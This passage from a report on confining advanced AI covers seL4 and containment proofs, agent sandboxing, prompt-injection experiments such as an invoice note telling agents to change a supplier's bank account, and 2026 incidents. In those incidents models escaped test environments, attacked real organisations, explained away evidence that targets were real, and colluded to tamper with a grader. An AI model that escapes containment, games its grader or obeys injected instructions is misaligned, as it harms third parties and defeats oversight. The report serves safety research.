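Dickson expects any guarantees about physical behaviour to hold only for short periods. For example, a proof about a reservoir no longer applies once silt has built up, the climate has changed and an outlet has rusted.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to calculate the effect of errors in the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a guarantee proved for $n$ steps holds in reality with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For a reservoir whose model has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong on any given day, this lower bound is 97% for a month, 69% for a year and less than 3% for ten years. The real probabilities may be higher, since many errors in the model would do no harm, but the proof does not guarantee this.

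Ammann therefore wants systems to check their observations against the world model while they run, and to raise an alarm when the two disagree. In some designs, a simpler backup controller would then take over. This should work well for a reservoir, where the operators might notice the silt years before it matters. It would help less if the first sign of an error were an accident.

Software changes, as do its surroundings. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from podcast interviews, including one with Yampolskiy. In their reconstruction, he argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of faults for a century or more, and that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, beyond the reach of any proof. The first problem is less serious if each new version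 gets a new proof before anyone runs it. Because of the second, the proof also depends on a container that controls where the system can write.

### What AI-written proofs have changed

Dickson predicted that advances in AI would come too late to help much with any of this. Omohundro replied by citing experts who expected AI to match mathematicians with doctorates at proving theorems by 2026. That forecast was right and, if anything, too cautious.

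Finding proofs has always taken most of the effort in formal verification, and that effort has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI can now do much of the searching, while a small checker rejects bad proofs. Ammann describes a similar method for physical systems, in which an AI searches for a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. For a marble in a bowl with friction, the certificate could be a formula for the marble's energy. One can prove that the marble will settle at the bottom by checking that its energy always falls until it stops, without calculating its path.

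People also use AI to write the verifiers. Two researchers built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck settled 3,108 of the 3,373 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded wrong answers.

These advances make it practical to prove more software correct and to renew a proof whenever the software changes, but they do much less to address the other objections. A faster prover does not help the reservoir's designers predict how much rain will fall or notice that they forgot to mention a village. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, the checker will accept a specification that omits the village, whether by mistake or on purpose. Ammann expects trust to become concentrated in the specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools to help people find gaps in them.

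The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on the safety of AI itself. It predicts that developers who built only verified tools would lose out to those who built generally capable systems. ARIA's change of plan gives this prediction some support, because its programme turned to securing software after general models advanced faster than expected. Verified software can still help to confine a general system that nobody can verify.

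## Proving that the container holds, 2009 to 2026

Some researchers prove that the software between an AI and the outside world works, and leave the AI itself unverified. They do this because nobody knows what most of the parameters in a large language model do, whereas the software can be a few thousand lines long and its programmers can explain every line. The researchers assume nothing about the AI's aims or intelligence, so their proof must cover every action the AI has a way to express at each step.

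Proving that the container holds doesn't require predicting what the AI will do, so the halting problem doesn't rule it out. The proof also stays valid when developers replace the AI with a more capable one, whereas a proof about a neural network applies only to that network.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's *kernel* is the part with unrestricted access to the hardware. It enforces the limits on every other program, so one fault in it can undo all of those limits. Moon and Varshney cite a fault in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary program take over the machine. The fault existed for nearly a decade before security researchers disclosed it in April 2026.

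Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported what they believed was the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel meets its specification. They kept the kernel down to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, partly by running device drivers as ordinary programs. The computer-checked proof was 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C. It took about 20 person-years, including building the tools, compared with 2.2 to design and write the kernel.

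The effort uncovered 144 faults in the code, in addition to 16 that ordinary use had already revealed. Many of the 144 were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but even simple mistakes could often crash the kernel or make it insecure.

Klein and colleagues used a method called *refinement*. They wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel responds to each request, then proved that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. Their model lets the programs running on the kernel do anything, whether "benign, buggy, or malicious". The proof therefore covers a superintelligence running as an ordinary program, although they wrote it with much simpler programs in mind.

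For some versions of the kernel, later proofs show that the machine code matches the C, and that a program cannot change data, block other programs' access to resources or obtain their confidential information without permission. seL4's developers report that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code, now about 10,000 lines, in more than 15 years of use. During the same period, people found small defects in every class of code that the proofs don't cover. This record is good evidence that the proofs work, and it suggests that an intelligent attacker should look for flaws in the code they don't cover.

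seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* gives a list of what can still go wrong:

- The proofs take about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, and 1,200 lines of start-up code, to be correct.
- The hardware must work as the model describes. If a cosmic ray changes a number in memory, the proofs no longer apply.
- Devices that can write directly to memory must be absent or well behaved.
- The secrecy proof covers the kernel's storage channels but not timing channels.

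The last exclusion matters for confinement because Lampson's covert channels include effects on the machine's speed. NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where much of this work took place, presented a proof of noninterference for the kernel's C code that excluded timing and required direct memory access to be switched off. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes work on timing protection and a multicore version as still under way. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, verification still takes longer than writing the software, so the kernel runs on more kinds of machine than the proofs cover.

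### Access capabilities

On most computers, a program has all the authority of the person who runs it. If Alice opens a calculator, it can usually read her letters. On seL4, a program starts with no authority. To use a resource, it needs an *access capability*, an unforgeable token that permits particular uses of one resource, such as reading a region of memory without changing it.

The kernel keeps a numbered list of each program's access capabilities. A program can ask to use number 3 on its list, but it can't add entries, because the list is in memory that no program can reach. If an AI that sorts emails has a capability only for the inbox, a message might persuade it to make a payment, but it can't do so because it has no way to reach the bank.

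### A small container and its proof

The kernel's rules concern memory and messages between programs. Designers also want rules about higher-level actions, such as which files an AI may read. Those rules usually belong in an *agent framework*, the software that turns a model's output into actions.

Suppose a framework lets an AI read files in one work folder and call two listed tools, a calculator and a calendar, for at most *N* steps in total. The AI can submit two types of action:

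```
log := empty
steps := 0

Read(path):
    if steps < N and path is in the work folder then
        steps := steps + 1
        add the read to log, and read the file
    else refuse

Call(tool):
    if steps < N and tool is on the list then
        steps := steps + 1
        add the call to log, and call the tool
    else refuse
```

The designer wants to prove that three things are always true: every read in the log is from the work folder, every call in the log is to a listed tool, and *steps* is at most *N*. As with the lift, the proof must show that this invariant holds at the start and that no step can break it.

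- At the start, the log is empty and *steps* is 0.
- The framework permits a read. The path is in the work folder, because the program has just checked. *Steps* was below *N*, so adding 1 leaves it at *N* or less.
- The framework permits a call. The tool is on the list, and *steps* again stays within the limit.
- The framework refuses an action. Nothing changes.

By induction, the invariant holds after any sequence of actions. With 50 files in the folder and a limit of 20 steps, there are about $2 \times 10^{34}$ permitted sequences of 20 actions. Nobody could test them all, but the four cases cover every one, along with every sequence that includes forbidden actions.

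Now suppose the AI's users complain that it can't do enough, and the designer adds one more action:

```
Run(command):
    if steps < N then
        steps := steps + 1
        run the command
    else refuse
```

The proof still succeeds because running a command adds no reads or calls to the log, and *steps* stays within its limit. But the command can read any file on the computer, or start a program that keeps working after the AI has used up its steps. The log no longer records everything the AI does, so the theorem no longer shows that the container holds.

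A more accurate model would include every effect of the command. The proof about files and tools would fail in that model, because a command can have almost any effect. The designer could still prove that the AI runs at most *N* commands, but a single command might do all the damage.

### The containment theorem

Moon and Varshney turned this kind of reasoning into a general method called containment verification. An AI can submit only *typed actions*, which come in a fixed set of kinds, such as "read" followed by a path. The framework responds to each action with a *boundary event*, the effect that crosses into the outside world. If the framework refuses an action, the boundary event is that nothing happens.

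The Dafny model represents the AI as a procedure with no body. The verifier has only the procedure's return type, so it must allow for every action of that type. Programmers call this *havoc*. It suits a superintelligence because the proof never relies on the AI being unable to think of something.

Each step has a state $s$ before it, an action $a$, an event $e$ and a state $s'$ after it. The policy $\Pi(s,a,e,s')$ is true if the step is acceptable. Moon and Varshney describe the framework twice, first with a simple model, $M$, which is easy to reason about, and then with a detailed model, $I$, which is closer to the program. For the small container, $M$ might keep only the set of files that the AI has read, while $I$ keeps them in order with the time of each read. A state of $M$ matches a state of $I$ if both contain the same files.

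The detailed description refines the simple one if three conditions hold:

1. Their starting states match.
2. Whenever their states match and $I$ takes a step, $M$ can take a step with the same action and a matching event, and their new states also match.
3. Whenever the step in $M$ satisfies its policy, the matching step in $I$ satisfies its own.

The theorem says that if $I$ refines $M$, and $M$ satisfies its policy for every possible sequence of actions, then

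$$\Pi_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) \text{ is true at every step } i, \text{ whatever actions the AI chooses.}$$

We can prove this by comparing the two descriptions, $M$ and $I$, as they run on the same actions. They match at the start and after every step. Every step in $M$ is acceptable, so every step in $I$ is too.

The theorem is easy, and most of the work is showing that a real framework meets its conditions. If the proof of refinement fails, Dafny reports this before anyone uses the framework. It gives no warning if an effect bypasses the interface, as with the command in the small container, or if the policy does not express what its author wanted.

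PocketFlow, the framework Moon and Varshney verified, shows how easily a policy can fall short. In the published proof, a read is acceptable if the text of its path begins with the name of the permitted folder. On most computers, such a path can still lead outside that folder, so the rule protects the files there only if other software first works out where the path leads.

The trusted base also includes the program that converts the model's text into a typed action. Relying on unverified code here is worrying, because the text comes directly from the system the container is meant to hold.

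### The test on PocketFlow

PocketFlow is a framework of about 100 lines with four kinds of action. Its policy has the same three rules as the small container. It allows reads only within one folder, calls only to listed tools, and a limited number of steps. Moon and Varshney had AI models write the specification, the detailed description and the proof.

An AI that can see a program might write a specification that merely describes what the program already does. To prevent this, the code was hidden from the AI while it wrote the safety rule. The results then had to pass three checks. Dafny had to accept the text as well formed. The proof also had to fail when its main invariant was removed, and again when an AI inserted a plausible mistake, because a proof that still succeeds after either change doesn't prove much.

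The method was tested on two workflows, one that reads files and another that searches documents to answer questions, in four runs, some with the code hidden and some with it visible. Every part passed all three checks, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Each path through a workflow took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to verify, and each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. This is much less effort than the 20 person-years spent on seL4, although PocketFlow is also far smaller and simpler.

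One of the successful specifications contained a safety rule that was trivially true. The document workflow could open only documents on an approved list, but the template for its safety rules had a place to record tool calls and none to record opened documents. When the AI could not see the code, it used the record of tool calls to represent opened documents, and the rule that every entry must be on the approved list worked as intended. When the AI could see the code, it detected the mismatch and left the record empty, so the rule had no entries to check.

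None of the checks caught this, because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every record mentioned in a safety rule can contain something. This would catch this mistake but not a rule that covers some dangerous actions and omits others, so a person still has to read the policy and think about what is missing.

### Running agents on seL4

Containment verification assumes that nothing bypasses the framework, and a kernel with access capabilities can help make that true. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a prototype in which every agent and every tool runs in its own *protection domain*, an isolated program with its own access capabilities. An agent can use a tool, or pass work to another agent, only if the designer has given it the means to do so.

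The main example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's bills. One reads email, another checks invoices, a third approves payments, a fourth makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work. The agents that approve and make payments cannot do each other's jobs. The kernel labels each call with a number that identifies the caller, so an agent can't impersonate another. It also gives each agent a limited share of processor time and can stop one without stopping the rest.

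All these permissions are fixed before the system starts, so a program can examine the whole team in advance. Alhindi used Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should have at most two of three properties: reading text from strangers, access to private data, and the ability to change something or send something out. Checked separately, all five agents obeyed the rule. But agents pass text to one another, and when the check included this, four of the five broke the rule.

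Alhindi sent the team an invoice with a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 of those the coordinator changed the account. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, the note reached none of the agents and no account was changed. The improvement came from limiting what could pass from the email to the agents, which works only when the team needs a few fixed facts rather than the whole message.

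*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes a simpler way for a team of agents to exceed a shared limit while each agent obeys its own. Two agents share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each can see only its own spending. If both spend their full amounts at once, they exceed the budget by $5,000. In Sterling's design, agents can only propose actions, and a single component that tracks the total accepts or refuses them. Sterling proves that this design preserves any stated invariant, whatever the agents propose.

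### How many attacks the kernel stopped

Alhindi also tested the kernel on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in the data an agent reads while doing a task. The test ran 249 attacks involving banking and workplace messages three times each on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The agent could use every function in one arrangement and only those its task needed in the other, but the model saw the same list of functions in both.

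| | Every function | Only the functions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed during an attack | 46% | 43% |
| Attacks that succeeded when the attacker controlled the agent's code | 248 of 249 | 67 of 248 (27%) |

The fall from 48% to 7% appeared in all three runs. Alhindi found no statistically significant drop in completed tasks, but the test without attacks had only 37 tasks, too few to rule out that the observed drop of ten percentage points was real.

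For the last row, a script took the model's place and made every call the attack required. These figures are more relevant to a superintelligence, because the 7% is partly due to a weak model's failure to carry out the attacker's instructions. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded without limits, 90 failed with limits even though the kernel refused none of the functions they needed.

Every attack that got through used only functions the task required. About half of those that fooled the model used the function for sending money, which the agent needed to pay a bill. The access capability let the agent send money but did not control who received it. A further rule could restrict payments to known suppliers, and Alhindi suggests adding such rules in a separate trusted program.

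Alhindi acknowledges the prototype's other limits. It used a test version of seL4 on a simulated processor, which the kernel's proofs do not cover, and the software that sets up the system is not fully verified. The experiment used one model and two of the benchmark's four groups of tasks. Each agent's permissions came from a model solution to its task, whereas a real designer would have to choose them before knowing the task and would probably allow more. The results show that access capabilities can stop many attacks, but not that this container is secure.

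### Checking add-ons and sandbox code

Agents also use *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that people share online. A harmful skill could bring an attacker's code into the container. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a survey that found at least one security weakness in 26.1% of 42,447 skills.

Bhardwaj's tool reads a skill's code before anyone installs it and checks whether the code could exceed its declared permissions. In a test on 540 skills, half of them malicious, it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms. Many of the 20 it missed relied on a misleading name, which nobody can detect from the code alone. Bhardwaj's theorem covers only excess permissions, and only within the behaviour that the analysis models. A skill that declares access to files and the internet could therefore send the files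 to a thief without exceeding its permissions. Bhardwaj has designed a way to enforce permissions while a skill runs, but it has not been built.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) comes closer to containment verification. It treats the model as an adversary that can submit any typed request, and it also analyses the scripts that a permitted request might start. A script that can run arbitrary code can't receive the highest rating, for the same reason that the "run" command broke the small container. The proof assumes that the analysis never misses an effect, but the published program searches the code for patterns and could miss effects that they don't describe. The guarantee also doesn't cover sensitive information that the model puts in an ordinary message to its user.

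Other work looks for faults in the sandbox's own code. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) responded to an incident in April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos escaped from a sandbox during a test of whether it could. Blain uses Z3, a program that either finds numbers that trigger a fault or proves that there are none. Suppose a program reserves memory for *n* items of 16 bytes each and stores the total in 32 bits. If *n* is $2^{28}$, the total is $2^{32}$, which is one more than 32 bits can hold, so it wraps around to 0 and the program reserves no memory. If the program first requires *n* to be below $2^{28}$, Z3 can prove that the total never wraps around.

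Blain reports similar faults in two NASA flight software systems, an encryption library and a messaging program, and the encryption library's developers fixed theirs. The method is useful because it works on existing code, which developers would otherwise have to replace with something like seL4. But none of the four programs was an AI sandbox, and each proof covered only a few lines from a much larger program. Blain argues that the method could have prevented the Mythos escape if the cause was an arithmetic fault, but Anthropic has not disclosed the cause.

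### How far the proofs reach towards superintelligence

If the proof is correct, no sequence of actions within its scope can break the small container's invariant, so greater intelligence doesn't help the AI find one. Few other safeguards have this property. A human reviewer or an AI monitor may catch a weak system's tricks but miss those of a stronger one.

A superintelligence would therefore have to exploit something the proof does not cover. It might use a fault in the program that reads its text, in the hardware, or in the unverified code beneath the framework, or it might send information through timing. People have already found faults in every class of unverified code in seL4, and a superintelligence would presumably find more. Designers can reduce this risk by running a verified framework on a verified version of the kernel, which would replace some of the framework's assumptions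 with theorems. Neither Moon and Varshney nor Alhindi built that combination, and the hardware would still be in its trusted base.

Alhindi's prototype also leaves the model itself outside the container. It sends each conversation to a model on a remote computer, and seL4 confines only the program that acts on the replies. This is a sensible way to limit an agent that uses a rented model, but confining a superintelligence would also require containing the computers that run it. Those would probably include many graphics processors, which normally read and write memory directly and so fall under one of seL4's main exclusions. A proof for the agent's small program is therefore far from a proof for the whole machine.

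Permitted actions can also do harm. Designers can deal with some cases by making the rules more exact, for example by limiting the size and recipients of payments. They can't do this for advice, so neither containment verification nor seL4 protects anyone from a misleading answer.

The guarantees are also strongest when the AI can do the least. Four kinds of action are enough to read some files and use a few tools, but people would want a superintelligence to write software, run experiments and design things they had never thought of. Moon and Varshney say that a framework with a larger interface needs more cases in its proof, and they have not yet tried one with dozens of kinds of action. AI-written proofs should make the extra cases easier to handle, but they won't make a general command safe, because the danger comes from what the command permits.

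A designer could let the AI run any command inside a protection domain that has its own memory, one narrow outlet and no other access. The AI could then write and test programs freely, and the kernel would stop those programs from affecting others, except in ways its proofs do not cover. This AI would be far more useful than one limited to four actions, but people can benefit from its work only after some of it leaves through the outlet. If they run a program it has written on an ordinary computer, the proof about the container does not cover what the program does there.

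## Confine, align or do not build: the dispute over strategy, 2023 to 2026

By late 2026 nobody had proved that any container would hold a superintelligence, and nobody could verify what goals such a system would have. People who accept both points still disagree about what to do. One camp would secure containment before anything else. Another would work mainly on alignment and keep confinement as a backup, and a third would stop anyone from building a superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe.

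### Containment first

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, is the best-known advocate of containment first. He uses the word more broadly than computer scientists do. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he called for "an overarching lock uniting cutting-edge engineering, ethical values, and government regulation" (quoted in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*). He gave air travel as an example of success because he thought strict licensing had made it extremely safe. Regulators decide who may build and fly an airliner, but the airliner itself isn't confined in Lampson's sense.

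Suleyman was fairly optimistic in 2023 because AI runs on physical chips and cables that people control, but he sounded more worried two years later. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) uses "contain" to mean "secure and control", which is closer to the narrow meaning, and "align" to mean making a system care enough about people not to harm them. A superintelligence that kept improving would have to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government would have to take part. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to do this.

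In January 2026 he wrote in a post on X, quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO*, that containment "has to come first" because alignment without it is "the equivalent of asking nicely".

The slogan has a good argument behind it. Developers learn how to align a system partly by getting it wrong, and confinement helps them survive their mistakes. But "asking nicely" undersells alignment, because training changes what a system tends to do. Developers may still want confinement, since it is hard to tell how well the training worked. Suleyman's case therefore depends mainly on how poorly developers can check a system's aims, and there is strong evidence that they check them poorly.

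His own plans show how hard it is to keep to this order. The same essay promises a personal AI companion to everyone who wants one, which would be almost the opposite of a confined system. In response, Suleyman proposes building specialised systems with limited autonomy, which he argues are easier to contain. One example is a diagnostic system from Microsoft that solved 85% of a medical journal's case challenges, on which doctors reach about 20% at most. He is probably right about containment, since a designer can specify exactly what a diagnostic system needs to output. But building specialised systems does nothing to contain the general systems that other companies are building.

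### Confinement as a backup

Bostrom recommended limiting a system's abilities only as a supplement to shaping its goals. Anthropic, a leading developer, takes a similar view. In a September 2026 assessment of its models' behaviour, it wrote that secure infrastructure will always be "only one of several necessary layers of defense", and that its Claude models should behave properly when the other layers fail.

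The main reason for this view is that containment depends on people, who make mistakes. A system with acceptable aims stays safe even if a technician plugs in the wrong cable, and after release, when it is no longer contained. The drawback is that developers may believe they have aligned a system when they haven't. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal how badly some of its models could behave.

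Suleyman also wants alignment, and Anthropic also wants secure containers, but their positions can lead to different decisions when a developer has a model that behaves well in every test and no container that would hold it if the tests were wrong. Someone who puts containment first should refuse to run that model, while someone who treats confinement as a backup might run it with more monitoring.

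### Not building it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks neither confinement nor alignment is ready. According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on building superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and control it, and the public firmly supports building it.

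*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two other MIRI researchers, proposes a treaty that would enforce such a ban through a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would forbid anyone to train a model with more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for training runs of between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips of 2025, worth about half a million dollars, outside a monitored site. The treaty would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train.

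The treaty also restricts research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limit on chips. The number of operations needed to reach a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, it would fall by a factor of $3^5 = 243$, and a model that takes 3,888 chips to train today would take 16, too few for an inspector to find by counting chips.

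Scher and colleagues also reject one of the main hopes for confinement, that people could use early, confined AI systems to work out how to align later ones. For this to work, either the early systems must already be aligned, or people must be able to get useful work out of misaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think each condition is unlikely on its face and that developers would struggle to be confident that either was met.

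Their doubt is too strong for mathematical proofs, which people can check without trusting the system that wrote them. It is reasonable for proposed training methods, because nobody can run a program to confirm that a new method will produce decent aims in a more intelligent successor. Much of alignment research is of this second kind.

The treaty also has a timing problem. Scher and colleagues say governments must act before anyone trains a model that can do much of the work of AI research. After that, inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be far more intrusive. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, partly because of what it expected from future models. The less intrusive version of the treaty may soon be out of date, and Scher and colleagues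 acknowledge that governments lack the will to sign even that one.

A ban would not remove the need for containers either, because existing models would stay in use, and several of those broke into real computer systems during 2026.

### Tests that reached the real world

AI companies test their models' hacking skills in simulated networks, partly to find out how dangerous the models are. During 2026 several of these tests affected real organisations. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models.

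Anthropic then reviewed the records of about 141,000 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. It found three incidents and published them on 30 July. It later found a fourth, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs and four models. In each case the model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected, and it gained unauthorised access to outside systems.

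CNN and The Indian Express reported in August and September that Meta and Google had confirmed similar cases, in which their models entered real companies' systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes another case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. It reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

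The cases have different causes, at least where the developers have described them.

| Case | Was the internet meant to be out of reach? | What went wrong first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | The models broke out |
| Anthropic, four incidents | Yes | Somebody had left the connection open |
| UK AI Security Institute | No, the testers had switched it on | The model exceeded its task |

### A broken box or a missing one

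Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos reads these events as ordinary lapses in security. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he had argued a week earlier that OpenAI's case was mostly about containment and that 30-year-old security practices still decide the outcome. He drew the same lesson from Anthropic's case. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

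This is convincing for Anthropic's incidents and for the British one, because a breach caused by misconfiguration doesn't show that a correctly configured container would fail. But a container includes the people who set it up and the procedures they follow, so a misconfigured test is a failed container. Experienced teams produced such failures repeatedly within a year. A machine-checked proof would not have prevented them. For example, an internet connection that nobody knows about would bypass the interface that Moon and Varshney's theorem covers.

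OpenAI's case is better evidence that confinement itself can fail, because the models got out of an isolated environment. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network was hardened but had no active defenders, and a set-up error helped the models by giving them extra starting access. Breaking into a network draws on many of the same skills as breaking out of a sandbox, though the tasks differ.

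The models' choices contributed to Anthropic's incidents, as did weak confinement. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated, but it has since withdrawn that account. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: they tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The September assessment examines both faults in detail.

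Three of the models behaved differently enough to be worth separating:

- Claude Mythos 5 kept saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic re-ran parts of the test with clearer signs that the setting was real, and the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its target was real. This may have been luck, because it carried on in most of the re-runs.
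- Claude Opus 4.7 understood that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that nobody had authorised this.

Anthropic found no sign that these models hid their actions, worked with other agents or had goals beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents did worse. They worked together and tried to tamper with the program that graded them. These incidents show that a system can be dangerous outside its container without plotting to escape for its own purposes, and none of them shows such a plot.

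The number of incidents gives little idea of how often this would happen. Anthropic's first three incidents came from six of about 141,000 runs, or one in 23,500, but in most of those runs the model may never have reached the internet. In the British test, where access was certain, the rate was more than one in five. The tests also differed in other ways, so neither figure measures how models behave in general, but the gap suggests that Anthropic's rate was low largely because the models often had no internet access.

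### Confidence in the box

Confinement can make people careless about other precautions, and Anthropic's incidents come close to a test of this worry. Its models ran without the safeguards against hacking that its public products include, which is standard in such tests because testers want to see the models' full abilities. Removing the safeguards was sensible only if the models stayed isolated, and nobody noticed that the isolation had failed. Anthropic later found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

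The testers removed the safeguards for a good reason, not out of overconfidence, and relied on the isolation to make this safe. This kind of false confidence is more worrying because telling people to be careful won't prevent it. A better remedy is to check the isolation separately each time somebody wants to relax another safeguard.

Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another set, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model's mistaken belief that the setting was simulated had undermined its own restraint, and these monitors accepted the same reasoning.

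### Time to do what?

Most defenders of confinement say that it gains time, but how useful that is depends on what people do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when calls for a pause first became prominent. He compares studying the risks of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can deceive and cheat well enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger.

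There is some evidence for this. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the test that Claude Mythos 5 had misread. In it, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Further alignment training also reduced the habit of explaining away evidence. A few months of study may therefore have produced a real improvement. However, the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so their rate could be higher or lower in a real setting.

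Improvement of this kind would not satisfy MIRI. A model that misbehaves less often in a copy of last summer's test has improved on one problem that researchers already know about. MIRI fears faults that appear only in far more capable systems, when nobody gets a second attempt. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough and would prepare for a pause lasting decades.

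Amodei and MIRI therefore disagree less about the value of time than about how much work alignment requires, which neither has a good way to measure. Confinement helps with the kind of study Amodei describes, because researchers can provoke bad behaviour without anyone getting hurt, but they cannot use it to find out how much they still have to learn.

### One careful developer among many

A container restrains only the system inside it. Suppose that ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of a disastrous escape, and that these chances are independent. Over twenty years the chance of at least one disaster is

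$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

If one developer contains its system perfectly, the combined risk from the other nine is still about 84%. If all ten halve their risk instead, the combined risk falls to 63%. A moderate standard that everyone follows therefore reduces risk much more than an excellent one that a single company follows, which is why Suleyman insists that containment is a task for everybody. He calls this a collective action problem, because less safe systems may be quicker to develop and freer to act.

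Delay is also limited by how soon competitors can catch up. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January, to better protect the models' parameters and improve their alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

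Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, hopes that good behaviour will spread through a "Race to the Top", in which talented people join the company with the best practices and its rivals copy those practices to compete. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. This probably works for practices that are easy to adopt. It is less likely to work for strict confinement, which would make a product worse, and Amodei concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real".

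Customers pay for AI systems that read their email, change their files and act on the internet, so a company that confines its best system has to explain to investors why it isn't selling it. Companies can resist this pressure for a while. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its defences against misuse improved, and some launches were delayed. But a model withheld from the public can still work inside the company, where it may help build its own successor, a job that requires access to some of the company's most sensitive code. Keeping a model from customers is therefore poor evidence that its developer has confined it well.

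### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law to deal with some of these problems. He opposes a halt as "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it might let authoritarian states get ahead and would deprive people of AI's benefits, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sets out the proposed rules, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or even a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with employee-level access, as supervisors do in some banks. If a model's abilities passed certain thresholds, the company would have to make matching progress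 in safety. It would also have to wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

Rules that cover internal use improve on rules that begin at release, because a confined system can fail long before then. The newest idea is the waiting period, which Amodei suggests the law should set at 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment, during which the model may still work on safety and security.

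A fixed wait usefully slows a fast process more than a slow one. Suppose a company takes a certain number of days to get from one model to the next and makes no progress while it waits.

| Days of research per model | Fewer models a year with a 14-day wait | Fewer models a year with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 43% |
| 30 | 32% | 75% |

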